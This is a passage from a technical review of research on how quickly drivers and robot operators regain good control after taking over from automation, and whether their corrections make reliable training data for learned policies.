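On the motorway, average lane position took 13 seconds to settle after the easiest task, 17 after the middle one and 22 after the hardest. The standard deviation of lane position (SDLP) settled in under 5 seconds after the two easier tasks and in 10 seconds after the hardest. Speed and the distance to the car in front did not settle within the minute. The researchers also simulated urban driving but left it out of this analysis because junctions and other events would have affected how people drove.

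The 22-second figure comes from a very small effect. Average lane position differed by about 3 centimetres between the easiest and hardest tasks, and drivers stayed closer to the centre of the lane after the hardest one. Melnicuk and colleagues do not consider this difference a safety problem. They removed the first 10 seconds before calculating when lane position settled, because drivers were still gripping the wheel and finding the centre of the lane. This kept those movements from distorting the estimate, but the method could not return a time below 10 seconds. A system would record the movements in those first 10 seconds as part of the correction.

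The problem was larger for SDLP, which peaked at almost 0.8 metres in the first 10 seconds and then stayed between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, while Melnicuk and colleagues give 0.2 to 0.3 metres as the usual upper range for normal driving. The drivers' control had stopped improving but was not necessarily normal. Part of the gap may come from the simulator, since people often find it harder to hold a lane when they can't feel the car move.

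Gruden and colleagues combined two simulator experiments in which 58 people made 704 takeovers on a city route while playing a puzzle game on a phone. The car gave them 5 seconds' notice. The researchers compared short windows of driving that began every 2 seconds, from 0 to 12 seconds after the takeover, and counted a measure as stable from the first window that did not differ significantly from any later one. The winding of the car's path stabilized after 8 seconds and speed after 8 to 10.

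The last window began at 12 seconds, so this design could not have detected a recovery that took 20 or 40 seconds. The drivers took over to deal with pedestrian crossings, change lanes at a complicated junction, or drive past a school or park, so the road required some of the early steering and braking. These results are good evidence that driving changes a lot in the first 8 seconds, but weak evidence that it is normal by the tenth second.

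Drivers' bodies took longer to settle than their steering. Heart rate began to fall only after about 8 seconds, and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with stress, had not settled when the observations ended. Gruden and colleagues suspect that people can drive reasonably well in this state but might cope worse with a second surprise. Heart rate is a poor substitute for measuring control, though. In the motorway drives at Warwick, heart rate settled sooner as the earlier task got harder (after 23, 18 and 16 seconds), while lane position took longer to settle.

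### Drivers who take minutes

Some estimates are far longer. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment by Neng Zhang and others in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after the takeover. *Response from Semi-Automated Vehicle Research Team* (Robinson, Fard and colleagues, 2024), a submission to Australian regulators by members of the same team, reports that some drivers spent 17% to 42% of their time out of lane for up to five minutes. Ten seconds per minute is 17%, so the two accounts probably describe the same drivers.

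These drivers had spent as little as 5 minutes working, resting or being entertained while the car drove itself. They did not notice that their driving had got worse. Drivers with less than 20,000 kilometres of experience did worse than those with more, but how long they had held a licence was a poor predictor of performance.

In the submission, Robinson and colleagues argue that Australia should disable the takeover function in Level 3 cars and make it a serious offence to do other tasks in them. They do not report how often the same people left their lane when they drove the simulator without a takeover. Someone who spends 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane would soon crash on a busy road, so some of these drivers may have struggled with the simulator itself. Still, Robinson and colleagues rightly criticise the other studies for mostly reporting averages and often excluding outliers.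 If three drivers recover in 10 seconds and a fourth takes 5 minutes, a graph of their average may show a quick improvement followed by a plateau, and the fourth driver's difficulties will look like part of normal driving.

### Why the estimates differ

In one experiment, drivers took much longer to feel stable after a takeover when the road situation was harder. In *A Study on Re-Engagement and Stabilization Time on Take-Over Transition* (2021), Kim, Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" aloud once they had got used to driving manually. The 84 drivers whose results they analysed took 11.5 seconds on average in ordinary conditions, 22.7 seconds with an obstacle ahead, and 28.6 seconds with an obstacle and heavy traffic. Everyone did the three drives in this order, and practice seems to have helped them take control, since their average response time fell from 4.7 to 3.1 seconds.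 The order therefore probably makes the effect of obstacles and traffic on stabilization time look smaller than it is.

| Study | Before the takeover | After the takeover | Time observed | Longest average stabilisation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merat and colleagues | Automation for 6 minutes, or until the driver looked away | Motorway with gentle curves | 60 s | 35–40 s (steering corrections) |
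| Melnicuk and colleagues | Recalling digits | Straight motorway | 60 s | 22 s (lane position) |
| Gruden and colleagues | Puzzle game on a phone | Crossings, lane changes, parking | up to 17 s | 8–10 s (speed) |
| Kim and colleagues | Reading on a phone | Motorway, with obstacles in two drives | about 150 s | 28.6 s (driver's own judgement) |

Even within a single study, the recovery time depends on the measure and the conditions. At Warwick, the same drivers on the same road took 10 seconds to recover by one measure and 22 by another, and a harder task beforehand added 9 seconds to the time for lane position. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, obstacles and traffic added 17 seconds. Differences of this size could produce most of the range from 8 to 40 seconds, even if the studies agree about how drivers recover.

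The measured settling time also depends on the width of the time window. When Gruden and colleagues used 2-second windows, speed settled after 10 seconds. With 5-second windows, it appeared to settle after 2 seconds, changed again as drivers accelerated, and settled a second time after 8 seconds. Window width also affects the Leeds results on quick steering corrections, because a 5-second window contains only 1.5 to 3 of the left-right cycles the researchers were trying to count.

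The studies also measure time from different moments. Gruden and colleagues count from the driver's steering or pedal input. Merat and colleagues count from the moment the automation switched off, so their first seconds may include time in which the driver had not yet responded. The Warwick researchers count from the end of a 10-second countdown, by which time the drivers had probably put their hands on the wheel and looked at the road. This may explain why SDLP peaked within 10 seconds at Warwick but only after 10 seconds at Leeds. Discarding the first 10 seconds of every correction would remove the worst weaving from the Warwick recordings but not from the Leeds ones.

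The biggest weakness of these studies is their baseline for normal control. Merat and colleagues, Melnicuk and colleagues and Gruden and colleagues all judged when control was normal from how it changed later in the same stretch of manual driving. If people drove slightly worse than usual for ten minutes, they would be counted as recovered as soon as their driving stopped changing. Kim and colleagues relied on drivers' own judgement, which could come too late or too early. Gruden and colleagues expect people to say "stable" late, because the car must have been steady for a while before they are convinced. But Robinson and colleagues described drivers who did not notice that they were driving badly, and people like them might say it too early.

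These four studies suggest that driving is still changing for at least 8 to 10 seconds after a typical takeover, and often for 20 seconds or more if the driver was busy beforehand or has an obstacle to avoid. None of them compared corrections with demonstrations by the same people on the same road, so they cannot show how much worse a correction is at any given second after the takeover.

### Steering for the wrong speed

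One reason for poor control is that drivers may not know how the car will respond. They learn from practice how far to turn the wheel for a given manoeuvre, and they begin each movement before they can see its result. If the car's response has changed since they last drove, their first movement will be the wrong size.

Speed is the most common cause of such a change. For a given steering angle, a car's sideways acceleration grows roughly with the square of its speed. A driver who switches on the automation at 30 miles per hour and takes over at 60 will therefore get about four times as much sideways acceleration from the same steering movement.

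Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested this in a real car on a closed course. Kubota (2016), writing for Stanford University, describes how the experiment worked:

1. Each driver completed a 15-second course with a straight and a lane change. They then took their hands off the wheel while the car drove itself back to the start. They did this four times.
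2. The researchers changed the steering, and the driver completed the course ten more times. The car still drove itself back after each run.
3. The researchers restored the original steering for another six runs.

The main change was to lower the steering ratio, the angle of the steering wheel divided by the angle of the road wheels, from 15:1 to 2:1. The same hand movement then turned the road wheels 7.5 times as far. This imitated the more sensitive steering that drivers feel at higher speed while keeping the car slow enough for a safe test. By the rough rule about sideways acceleration, a 7.5-fold change is equivalent to speeding up by a factor of about 2.7, for example from 25 to 68 miles per hour. This is a large change, but a car could go through it when joining a motorway from a slip road.

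The researchers told drivers about the change in advance and let them try the steering on the straight, but the drivers still turned too far. In Popular Science's *New study*, Harbott said that drivers overshot the first big movement and then made many more steering oscillations to correct it. When the original steering returned, drivers who had adapted to the sensitive steering did not turn the wheel far enough. They stayed on the course throughout, so counting only crashes or missed turns would not have revealed these errors.

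Ilana Nisky, a co-author, attributes this to the difference between explicit and implicit learning. The drivers knew that the steering was more sensitive and could plan to turn the wheel less, but the part of the brain that controls practised movements had to learn the new response from experience. The undershoot supports this explanation, because drivers relying only on a conscious plan could have dropped it as soon as they learned that the steering was back to normal.

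Russell and colleagues found, however, that drivers returned to their usual steering without a period of adjustment after a change in how heavy the wheel felt. *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties* (Russell, 2015) concludes that drivers adapt their steering according to the angle of the wheel, not the force needed to turn it. In another of Russell's tests, the car imitated driving on ice, and how much people had to adapt depended on their driving style. Twenty-two people took part in the 2016 experiment, but some seem to have experienced only the change in force, so fewer probably dealt with the altered ratio.

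Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019) report in *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving* that drivers recovered over 1 to 2 minutes. That is longer than the stabilisation times in most simulator studies, but the results are hard to compare because these drivers had only one lane change in each 15-second run to learn from. A driver on a winding road would get feedback on every bend and might adapt sooner.

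Perhaps drivers could adapt before taking over by watching the scenery go by faster. Mole and colleagues tested this idea with 20 people in a simulator. In each trial, the car drove itself around a bend for 10 to 12 seconds while drifting towards the outside of the road. The driver then had 10 seconds to steer it back to the centre. The car always travelled at 30 miles per hour, but the researchers could move the texture of the ground so that the car seemed to go 50% faster or slower.

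During manual driving, people ended up closer to the inside of the bend when the ground moved too fast than when it moved too slowly. The average difference was probably between 3 and 17 centimetres. When the researchers altered the ground's speed only during automated driving and corrected it at the takeover, they found no reliable difference. The drivers had apparently not adjusted their steering to what they saw while the car was driving itself.

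In this experiment, failing to adapt was harmless because the apparent speed returned to normal at the takeover. Mole and colleagues infer that it would cause errors if the car had really changed speed, since drivers would start with steering suited to the old speed. The inference is reasonable but indirect. The drivers might have adapted while watching and then readjusted almost instantly, although the researchers think this is unlikely because steering errors took a few seconds to build up in earlier experiments. People in a real car can also feel it accelerate and look at the speedometer. But the drivers at Stanford knew their steering had changed and still got it wrong, so a speedometer may not help much.

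This problem should not affect every takeover. A driver who switches on the automation at 65 miles per hour and takes over at the same speed two minutes later has no obvious reason to misjudge the steering. The problem should matter more if the car has moved from a traffic jam to open road, or if rain has started, since the driver last steered.

### Random and systematic errors

A driver who wobbles around the right path makes a different kind of error from one who always turns too far. Suppose the best steering angle at some moment is 5 degrees. Four drivers who choose 3, 7, 4 and 6 degrees make random errors, and their average is exactly right. Four who choose 7, 8, 7 and 8 make a systematic error, and their average is 2.5 degrees too large. In general, if a* is the best action, driver i's action is

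aᵢ = a* + b + eᵢ

where b is the systematic error that all the drivers share and eᵢ is a random error that averages zero. The average squared error is b² + σ², where σ² is the variance of the random part. Recording more drivers gives a more precise average, but that average approaches a* + b, however many drivers there are. A developer who trains on corrections therefore needs to know how much of the error is systematic.

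Most measures of control can't distinguish overshooting from unsteady steering. The standard deviation of lane position (SDLP) rises when a driver turns too far and comes back, but also when the driver's hands are unsteady. Average lane position can also hide overshooting, because overshoots to the left and right cancel out. To separate the two kinds of error, researchers need many people to perform the same manoeuvre and must know what good steering would look like.

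Russell and colleagues came close to this by having every driver repeat the same lane change and comparing their steering with how they had steered before. Drivers systematically overshot after the steering ratio changed and undershot after it changed back. The oscillations after the overshoot may have been partly random, but they began with an error the drivers shared. Mole and colleagues also recorded the direction of errors, measuring how far they were towards the inside or outside of the bend. Both groups deliberately changed the steering or the scenery, so their results show that takeovers can produce systematic errors, but not how often they do.

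In the 704 takeovers analysed by Gruden and colleagues, drivers on average slowed down immediately and then accelerated again. These changes may not show what speed the drivers thought was right. Pressing the brake was one way to take control in that simulator, so some drivers may have braked only to switch off the automation. A recording of the pedals would not distinguish them from drivers who braked because a child was about to cross the road.

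### After longer periods of automated driving

Most of these estimates come from takeovers after only a few minutes of automated driving: 2.5 minutes at Warwick, 3 in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and 6 in one of the drives at Leeds. Someone supervising a car on a long motorway journey might be in a worse state when they take over.

Simulator evidence is mixed on whether longer automated driving makes takeovers worse. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and others in which people performed equally well after 5 and 20 minutes of automation, although they were slower to look back at the road after 20. They also cite Bourrelly and others, who found that takeovers were worse after longer automated driving, and they think fatigue is the likely cause. The results are compatible if takeovers get worse only after more than 20 minutes of automation, or if drivers lose alertness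 before their driving suffers.

What drivers do during that time may matter as much as how long it lasts. Robinson and colleagues found that people who had been resting or watching entertainment took over worse than people who had been writing emails. At Warwick, by contrast, drivers given a harder mental task took longer to stabilise their control, but even the easiest task there required them to speak every few seconds, so no one was idle. Melnicuk and colleagues note that people perform difficult tasks poorly when they are either barely alert or overloaded, which could account for both findings. Somebody who has spent an hour watching a car or robot work without incident is more likely to be barely alert than overloaded.

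The steering errors at Stanford probably depend less on how long the automation has been driving than on how much the driving conditions have changed in that time. A longer automated stretch gives the speed, road surface and weather more time to change, but a car can double its speed in 20 seconds. A short stretch that ends at a very different speed could therefore cause a larger error in the driver's first movement than an hour at a constant speed.

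## Do the simulator findings hold on test tracks and public roads?

An experiment on a test track near Gothenburg gave a much milder result than the simulator studies. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) asked 17 Volvo employees to follow a robot-driven car at 60 to 70 km/h and steer through cones that imitated roadworks. For part of the time, their car seemed to drive itself while they played a game on a tablet, but a person in the back seat was driving it (researchers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment).

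Each participant went through the cones once for practice, once during manual driving, and twice after a takeover, following 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation. Nobody crashed. After automation, people began steering around the cones at about the same time as in manual driving or slightly earlier. On average, they began 3.0 seconds before the first cone in the manual run, 3.4 seconds before it after 4.5 minutes of automation, and 3.2 seconds before it after 14 minutes.

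Their driving did change a little. Average top speed rose by about 3 km/h, and peak sideways acceleration was 23% higher after the long stretch. One earlier simulator experiment found a 70% rise. Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that drivers slowed down while they felt for the pedals, then sped up to catch the car ahead and entered the cones at a higher speed.

Here the same people drove the same course with and without a recent takeover, which is close to the comparison a developer needs. A car that learned from these corrections would take the roadworks about 3 km/h faster than one that learned from the same people's ordinary driving, a difference that hardly matters at these speeds.

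The length of the automated stretch made little difference to how people drove, but it mattered more for the takeover itself. Drivers had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds to switch the automation off. Four of the 17 let go too early after 14 minutes of automation, while none did after 4.5 minutes. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute this more to the buttons than to fatigue. The track result doesn't rule out the effects that other experiments found after 50 minutes or an hour.

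### Why the track result was milder

Pipkorn and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is the test environment. In a real car, drivers feel every movement through the seat and the steering wheel, and simulators may exaggerate the effects of automation. The researchers cite an experiment by Eriksson and others in which people took 1.4 seconds longer to take over in a simulator than on the road.

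The second explanation is timing. On the track, the takeover request came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones came into view, so nearly everyone had their hands on the wheel before they could see the cones. In the simulator experiments with larger effects, the request and the hazard appeared together, so some of the harm attributed to automation may have come from the time people needed to get into position.

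The track experiment differed from the earlier ones in both respects, so it can't show which difference mattered more. Practice may also have hidden a small loss of skill, because everyone did the manual run before the automated ones and had therefore driven through the cones at least twice before first meeting them after a takeover.

The early request also limits how far the result applies to training data. Drivers took about 3 seconds to switch the automation off and reached the first cone 9 to 11 seconds after the request, so they had typically been in control for 3 or 4 seconds before they began to steer around anything. When someone grabs the wheel because the car is heading for a barrier, their correction starts immediately with the difficult manoeuvre.

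### Takeover requests in real traffic

On public roads, too, people take over safely but need time to pay full attention to the road. Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023), in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, gave each of 30 drivers four takeover requests, each after 5 or 6 minutes in a Wizard of Oz car. Before each request, the drivers could read or use their phones. All of them switched the automation off within 10 seconds, but in 72% of cases they looked at the instrument panel first. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, reports that about 5% took over without looking at the road ahead.

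*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024) compared where these drivers looked after a takeover request with where they looked when driving the same route manually. In manual driving, they looked at the road ahead about 75% of the time. One second after a takeover request, only 8% were looking there. Over the first 6 seconds the figure was 34%, and it took about 15 seconds to return to the manual level.

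This is good evidence that the simulator findings on situation awareness hold on real roads, because it compares the same people on the same stretches of road. The size of the effect probably depends on the car's display. The request appeared in the instrument panel with a shrinking bar showing the time left, and two more bars moved together as drivers held down the buttons. Drivers therefore had good reason to look down, and a simpler switch might let them look up sooner. The researchers also chose the 15-second boundary by looking at a graph.

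In a study by Naujoks and others on German motorways, which the track researchers cite, all drivers stabilised their control of the car within 5 seconds of a non-urgent takeover. This is shorter than most simulator estimates and suggests that the longest estimates do not apply to routine motorway takeovers. However, drivers may steer steadily before their attention has fully recovered.

Drivers who are supervising the car respond quickly, but a takeover request can distract them from the road. Cadillac's Super Cruise steers and controls speed on mapped motorways, and drivers can take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks that they are watching. Fourteen people from the Boston area each drove a car with this system for a month. When the system signalled them to take over, they started steering after 2.4 seconds on average if both hands were off the wheel, and after 1.8 seconds if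 at least one was on it. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 19 metres in those extra 0.6 seconds. Before the signal, drivers looked at the road about 80% of the time. Afterwards they looked at it less and at the instrument panel more, and their eyes began to return to the road only after about 6 seconds.

### Takeovers that drivers start themselves

In human-gated training there is no takeover request, so it is harder to tell when the correction begins. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars ran openpilot, driver-assistance software that can either drive the car or record what the manufacturer's system does. They kept 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car, excluding turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. In 65.6% of the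 takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off. A developer who starts each correction at the switch-off would miss the driver's first movement or attribute it to the machine.

Most takeovers on motorways are undramatic. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of eight men driving Cadillacs with Super Cruise and eight driving Teslas with Autopilot. For the 10 seconds after each takeover, they measured the change in speed, the strongest acceleration and braking, and how far the driver turned the wheel. They then used hierarchical clustering to group similar takeovers, settling on four groups for Super Cruise and five for Autopilot.

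| Type of takeover | Super Cruise | Autopilot | Mean speed at takeover (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (little change in speed or steering) | 143 (67%) | 324 (62%) | 63 |
| Braking | 52 (24%) | 119 (23%) | 58 and 52 |
| Accelerating | 12 (6%) | 42 (8%) | 24 and 26 |
| Evasive manoeuvre | 7 (3%) | 25 (5%) | 12 and 18 |
| Swerve to the right | none | 14 (3%) | 14 |

Many of these drivers were planning ahead. After about 40% of the normal takeovers, the car reached a slip road or a minor road within a minute. When drivers braked as they took over, the exit tended to be closer, or they were about to meet slow traffic. When drivers accelerated as they took over from Super Cruise, they were behind slow vehicles and the system had cut the car's speed sharply. They may have thought it had braked too much.

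The groups are based on how the cars moved, so they don't show why the drivers acted as they did. Someone who turns the wheel 60 degrees at 14 miles per hour may be dodging another car or turning into a side street. The percentages are also rough because they come from only 16 drivers, all men.

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked drivers for their reasons. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars that controlled their own speed while the driver steered. The cars slowed down for bends, lower speed limits and vehicles ahead. After each intervention, the driver handed control back and recorded a voice note about what they had done, why they had done it and what they would have preferred. They intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes. With each driver given equal weight, the reasons were:

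- personal preference, such as wanting to go faster on a straight road or through a roundabout (53.7%);
- traffic situations that the system was not designed for, such as red lights and giving way (27.7%);
- wrong information about the speed limit or the vehicle ahead (12.3%);
- accidental, unexplained or other interventions (about 6%).

Preferences would make up a somewhat smaller share of training data from takeovers, because some of these interventions were not takeovers. Nearly half of the preferences concerned speed on straight roads, and in almost three-quarters of those cases the driver only changed the target speed with a lever. Excluding these lever adjustments would lower the share of preferences to roughly 43%.

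Corrections of this kind are probably a better guide to what people want than emergency takeovers, because nothing forces the driver to hurry. Developers may still not want to copy them, since 15 of the 17 drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit at least once. Preferences also varied, with six drivers making more than 80% of the interventions to brake later for a lower speed limit. A car that learned from all 17 drivers together might brake at a point that suits neither those six nor the other 11.

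The voice notes came from people who knew the system and the route well, and Schwager and colleagues had told them to use the system as much as possible. A supervisor on an unfamiliar road would probably intervene less often over matters of taste. However, 13 of the 17 people were satisfied with how the car behaved when they did not intervene. This somewhat supports learning methods that treat the absence of a takeover as approval.

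Drivers also need several seconds to finish the manoeuvre they took over to make. In *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*, Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020) recorded 23 BMW employees using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, on a busy motorway near Munich. The drivers switched it off 119 times, usually by braking. Their speed then fell for 8 to 9 seconds in light or medium traffic and for 4 seconds in dense traffic. The distance to the car in front changed significantly for 3 seconds at most. When drivers pressed the accelerator to override the system, their speed rose for 3 to 5 seconds.

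Varotto and colleagues interpret these periods as the time drivers need to stabilise their behaviour, but the figures do not show that anything was wrong with the driving. In light traffic, drivers slowed by about 20 km/h, which takes 8 seconds at a gentle 0.7 metres per second squared, however well prepared the driver is. A developer who discarded those seconds as unstable would lose the part of the correction that shows what the driver wanted.

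### Was the driver already watching?

A driver who chooses to intervene has usually noticed something, so simulator results from people who were playing games on a phone may overstate the problem for human-gated training. The reasons the Porsche drivers gave support this objection, since a driver has to be paying attention to object to the car's speed through a roundabout.

Expert supervisors can also stay attentive when the automation doesn't require it. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors through Dutch traffic jams in a Wizard of Oz car that imitated conditional automation. The assessors took over 43 times without a takeover request. Thinking aloud, they described checking their mirrors and the neighbouring lanes while the system was supposedly driving. But the researchers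 had told them to monitor the system, so they may have been more attentive than ordinary users. They also sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have controlled the car.

Less expert drivers do not always watch the road, even when it is their job. The gaze researchers in Gothenburg cite a track experiment in which people supervising an assisted car looked away for up to 40 seconds when the car gave no reminders. Some of them would presumably look up just in time to see a hazard and take over at once, knowing as little about the situation as a distracted driver when they began to correct the car.

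Even drivers who watch the road can react too late. Pipkorn describes an experiment in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable assisted car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes to reveal a rubbish bag or a stationary dummy car, and the assisted car neither reacted nor gave a warning. All the drivers were paying close attention to the road, and all but one looked surprised, yet some steered too late or not at all and hit the object. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help. Everyone who crashed had reported high trust in the car and said in interviews that they had expected it to avoid the object.

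The drivers who never steered would contribute no corrections to a training set. The experiment was an extreme case, because the car drove almost perfectly for half an hour and gave people good reason to trust it. Operators who train a robot see it fail much more often, so they will probably be quicker to doubt it.

The objection is therefore strongest for situation awareness. An attentive supervisor is less likely to act without fully understanding the situation, but may still wait too long because they expect the system to handle it. Attention also does little to restore a driver's feel for the steering, as the Stanford experiment with altered steering showed.

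### Comparing corrections with manual driving

Without a manual baseline in the same situation, road recordings can't show whether a takeover made someone's driving worse. Harsh braking, for example, may only mean that the driver started late. If a car is closing at speed v on a vehicle d metres ahead that keeps a constant speed, the driver can just avoid a collision by braking steadily at

a = v² / (2d)

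With a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 40 metres, the required braking is 1.25 metres per second squared. If the driver waits 2 seconds, the gap shrinks to 20 metres and the required braking doubles to 2.5. A driver with perfect control would therefore brake twice as hard, and a policy would be right to copy this response in the same position, since the only fault would be the delay in intervening.

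Wang and Zhou's results are hard to interpret. They examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the 5 seconds after the switch-off than in the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. They may have braked too weakly at first, but the time to collision would also keep falling for a while if someone who had been driving throughout began to brake in the same position, because any driver needs a moment to press the pedal and slow the car.

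Wang and Zhou also fitted a mathematical model of braking to the 5 seconds after the switch-off in 822 of the takeovers, then used it to predict how a person would have driven before the switch-off. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted. This suggests that even the first seconds of a correction contain useful information about how people want a car to brake. However, the method assumes that driving just after a takeover is a good standard for human driving, which is the point in question. If people brake too hard in those seconds, the model will also predict braking that is too hard.

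Varotto and colleagues compared corrections with the same person's manual driving, though for only two drivers. They selected moments when the driver was approaching a slower vehicle at similar distances and relative speeds. One driver slowed down at 1.15 metres per second squared just after switching off the cruise control and at 0.18 during later manual driving. The other slowed down at 0.72 and 0.20. Varotto and colleagues conclude that drivers react more strongly in the seconds after they resume control.

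If that is right, a policy that imitates these corrections will brake several times harder than the drivers it learns from normally do. But the comparison is seriously weakened by how the takeovers happened. Most drivers switched the system off by braking, so the data from just after a takeover mostly come from drivers who had already decided to brake. They may have seen something that distance and relative speed do not capture, such as a car about to cut in or an exit coming up. The later manual driving was not selected this way. The samples were also tiny, with 17 one-second observations per condition for the first driver and seven for the second, and several of these may come from the same takeover.

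Researchers can make a fairer comparison on a test track by putting the same person in the same position at the same speed, with and without a takeover. The Gothenburg experiment came close to this. Ordinary road data will rarely contain such pairs, because people who drive the whole way seldom end up in the positions where takeovers happen.

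## Are corrections to robots measurably worse than ordinary demonstrations?

In the most direct measurement so far, people's corrections to a simulated robot scored clearly worse than ordinary demonstrations. The comparison is easier in simulation than on the road because researchers can train a policy that does the task well and use it to judge every action a person takes.

In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks involving lifting, placing and assembling objects. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a knob they pushed in the direction they wanted the arm to move. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

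The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task, with a value function that estimates how close the arm is to success. They scored each action as

suboptimality = n(s, a) / n(s, a*)

where n(s, a) is the number of steps to the goal after action a in situation s, and a* is the best action in that situation. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 2 means that the arm will take twice as long as it needed to. Corrections averaged 3.16 and human demonstrations averaged 1.91. The corrections scored worse than demonstrations for all eight participants.

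A second measure scores each correction as a whole: the number of steps closer to the goal it brought the arm, divided by the number of steps it lasted. A 20-step correction that takes the arm from 50 steps away to 40 scores 0.5. A correction at the reference policy's pace scores 1. In total, 83.0% of the corrections scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below zero, meaning the arm ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

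Even so, the person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant.

### How much of the gap is real?

The 83.0% figure is less worrying than it may seem, because somebody working at 95% of the reference policy's pace would count as slower. Teegavarapu and colleagues also give no matching figure for demonstrations. The 30.1% figure is more worrying, because a competent person should rarely leave the arm worse off.

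Both measures depend on which action the reference policy ranks highest. If it has learned to grasp an object from the left, a person who moves round to grasp it from the right may seem to be losing progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues think people often chose a different but workable strategy. They found that the robot's final policy ranked other actions above the people's corrections in the situations where they had intervened, although the policy and the people both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time.

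The number of steps to the goal is also an estimate. Each extra step lowers the value function by about 1%, so a value estimate that is 10% too low adds roughly ten steps to that number. Such errors are probably more common for corrections, which tend to start in awkward positions that a good policy rarely reaches.

The averages are also surprisingly high for a score that measures the effect of a single action and assumes that the reference policy takes every later step. One wrong movement should usually add about two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. From 20 steps away, that gives a score of 1.1. For the average to reach 3.16, some actions must have added many steps, for example by dropping the object, or the score must have exaggerated how many they added.

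The ratio exaggerates small losses near the goal. Ten wasted steps give a score of 3 if the arm needed 5 more steps, but 1.2 if it needed 50. If people tended to make corrections close to the goal, corrections would have a higher average score than demonstrations even if people wasted no more steps in them.

Harder situations could also account for part of the gap. The score compares actions taken from the same position, so it adjusts for distance but not for difficulty. There is less room for error when the arm has half-grasped an object than when it is approaching one across an empty table. A person might do just as badly with a half-grasped object if they had been in control all along.

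These problems affect demonstrations too, so they can explain the gap only if they affect corrections more. They probably do, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it is large and appears for every participant. Corrections in this study were most likely worse than demonstrations, but the averages are not reliable evidence that they were 65% worse.

The study doesn't break down its results by time since the takeover, so it shows that corrections were worse but not that the first seconds were the cause. If they were, the average score should start high and fall towards 1.91 as the person settles in. If it stayed near 3 throughout, the difficulty of the situation or the person's choice of strategy would be a better explanation. The researchers could check this from their recordings.

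### When do people step in?

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when the robot has failed to make progress for a while. The robot's last action before a takeover was, on average, about as good as its actions at other times, but the estimated value had usually levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. This can happen when a robot moves back and forth between two positions, since each movement is harmless but together they achieve nothing.

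The researchers tested three ways of predicting takeovers on data that they had set aside:

| Prediction based on | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random guessing at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

A single bad action is therefore a weak predictor of intervention, but it is better than chance. The robot's recent progress is a better predictor, though more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. Participants may also have been following instructions, since Teegavarapu and colleagues describe them as intervening when the robot seemed unsuccessful or was making too little progress.

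The robot may have been doing worse than stalling when people took over. The best-fitting rule predicted a takeover if the value was more than 0.158 lower than it had been nine steps earlier, on a scale where success is worth 1. A drop from 0.80 to 0.64 would mean that the arm had gone from about 22 steps away from success to about 44. People who wait for that kind of evidence will start their corrections well after the mistake that caused the drop.

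How long people wait to correct a robot also depends on how well it has done so far. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a real robot arm as it placed 64 shapes in holes of the matching colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it at any time. Without correction, the arm's planned movements would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half the participants and 75% for the other half.

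| | Robot that usually failed | Robot that usually succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the takeover, for direct movements | 4.6% | 14.2% |

People who often saw the robot fail waited longer and missed more failures, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. In the test-track experiment, by contrast, drivers trusted a highly reliable car for too long. The results may differ because a robot that fails a quarter of the time still gives people a reason to watch it closely.

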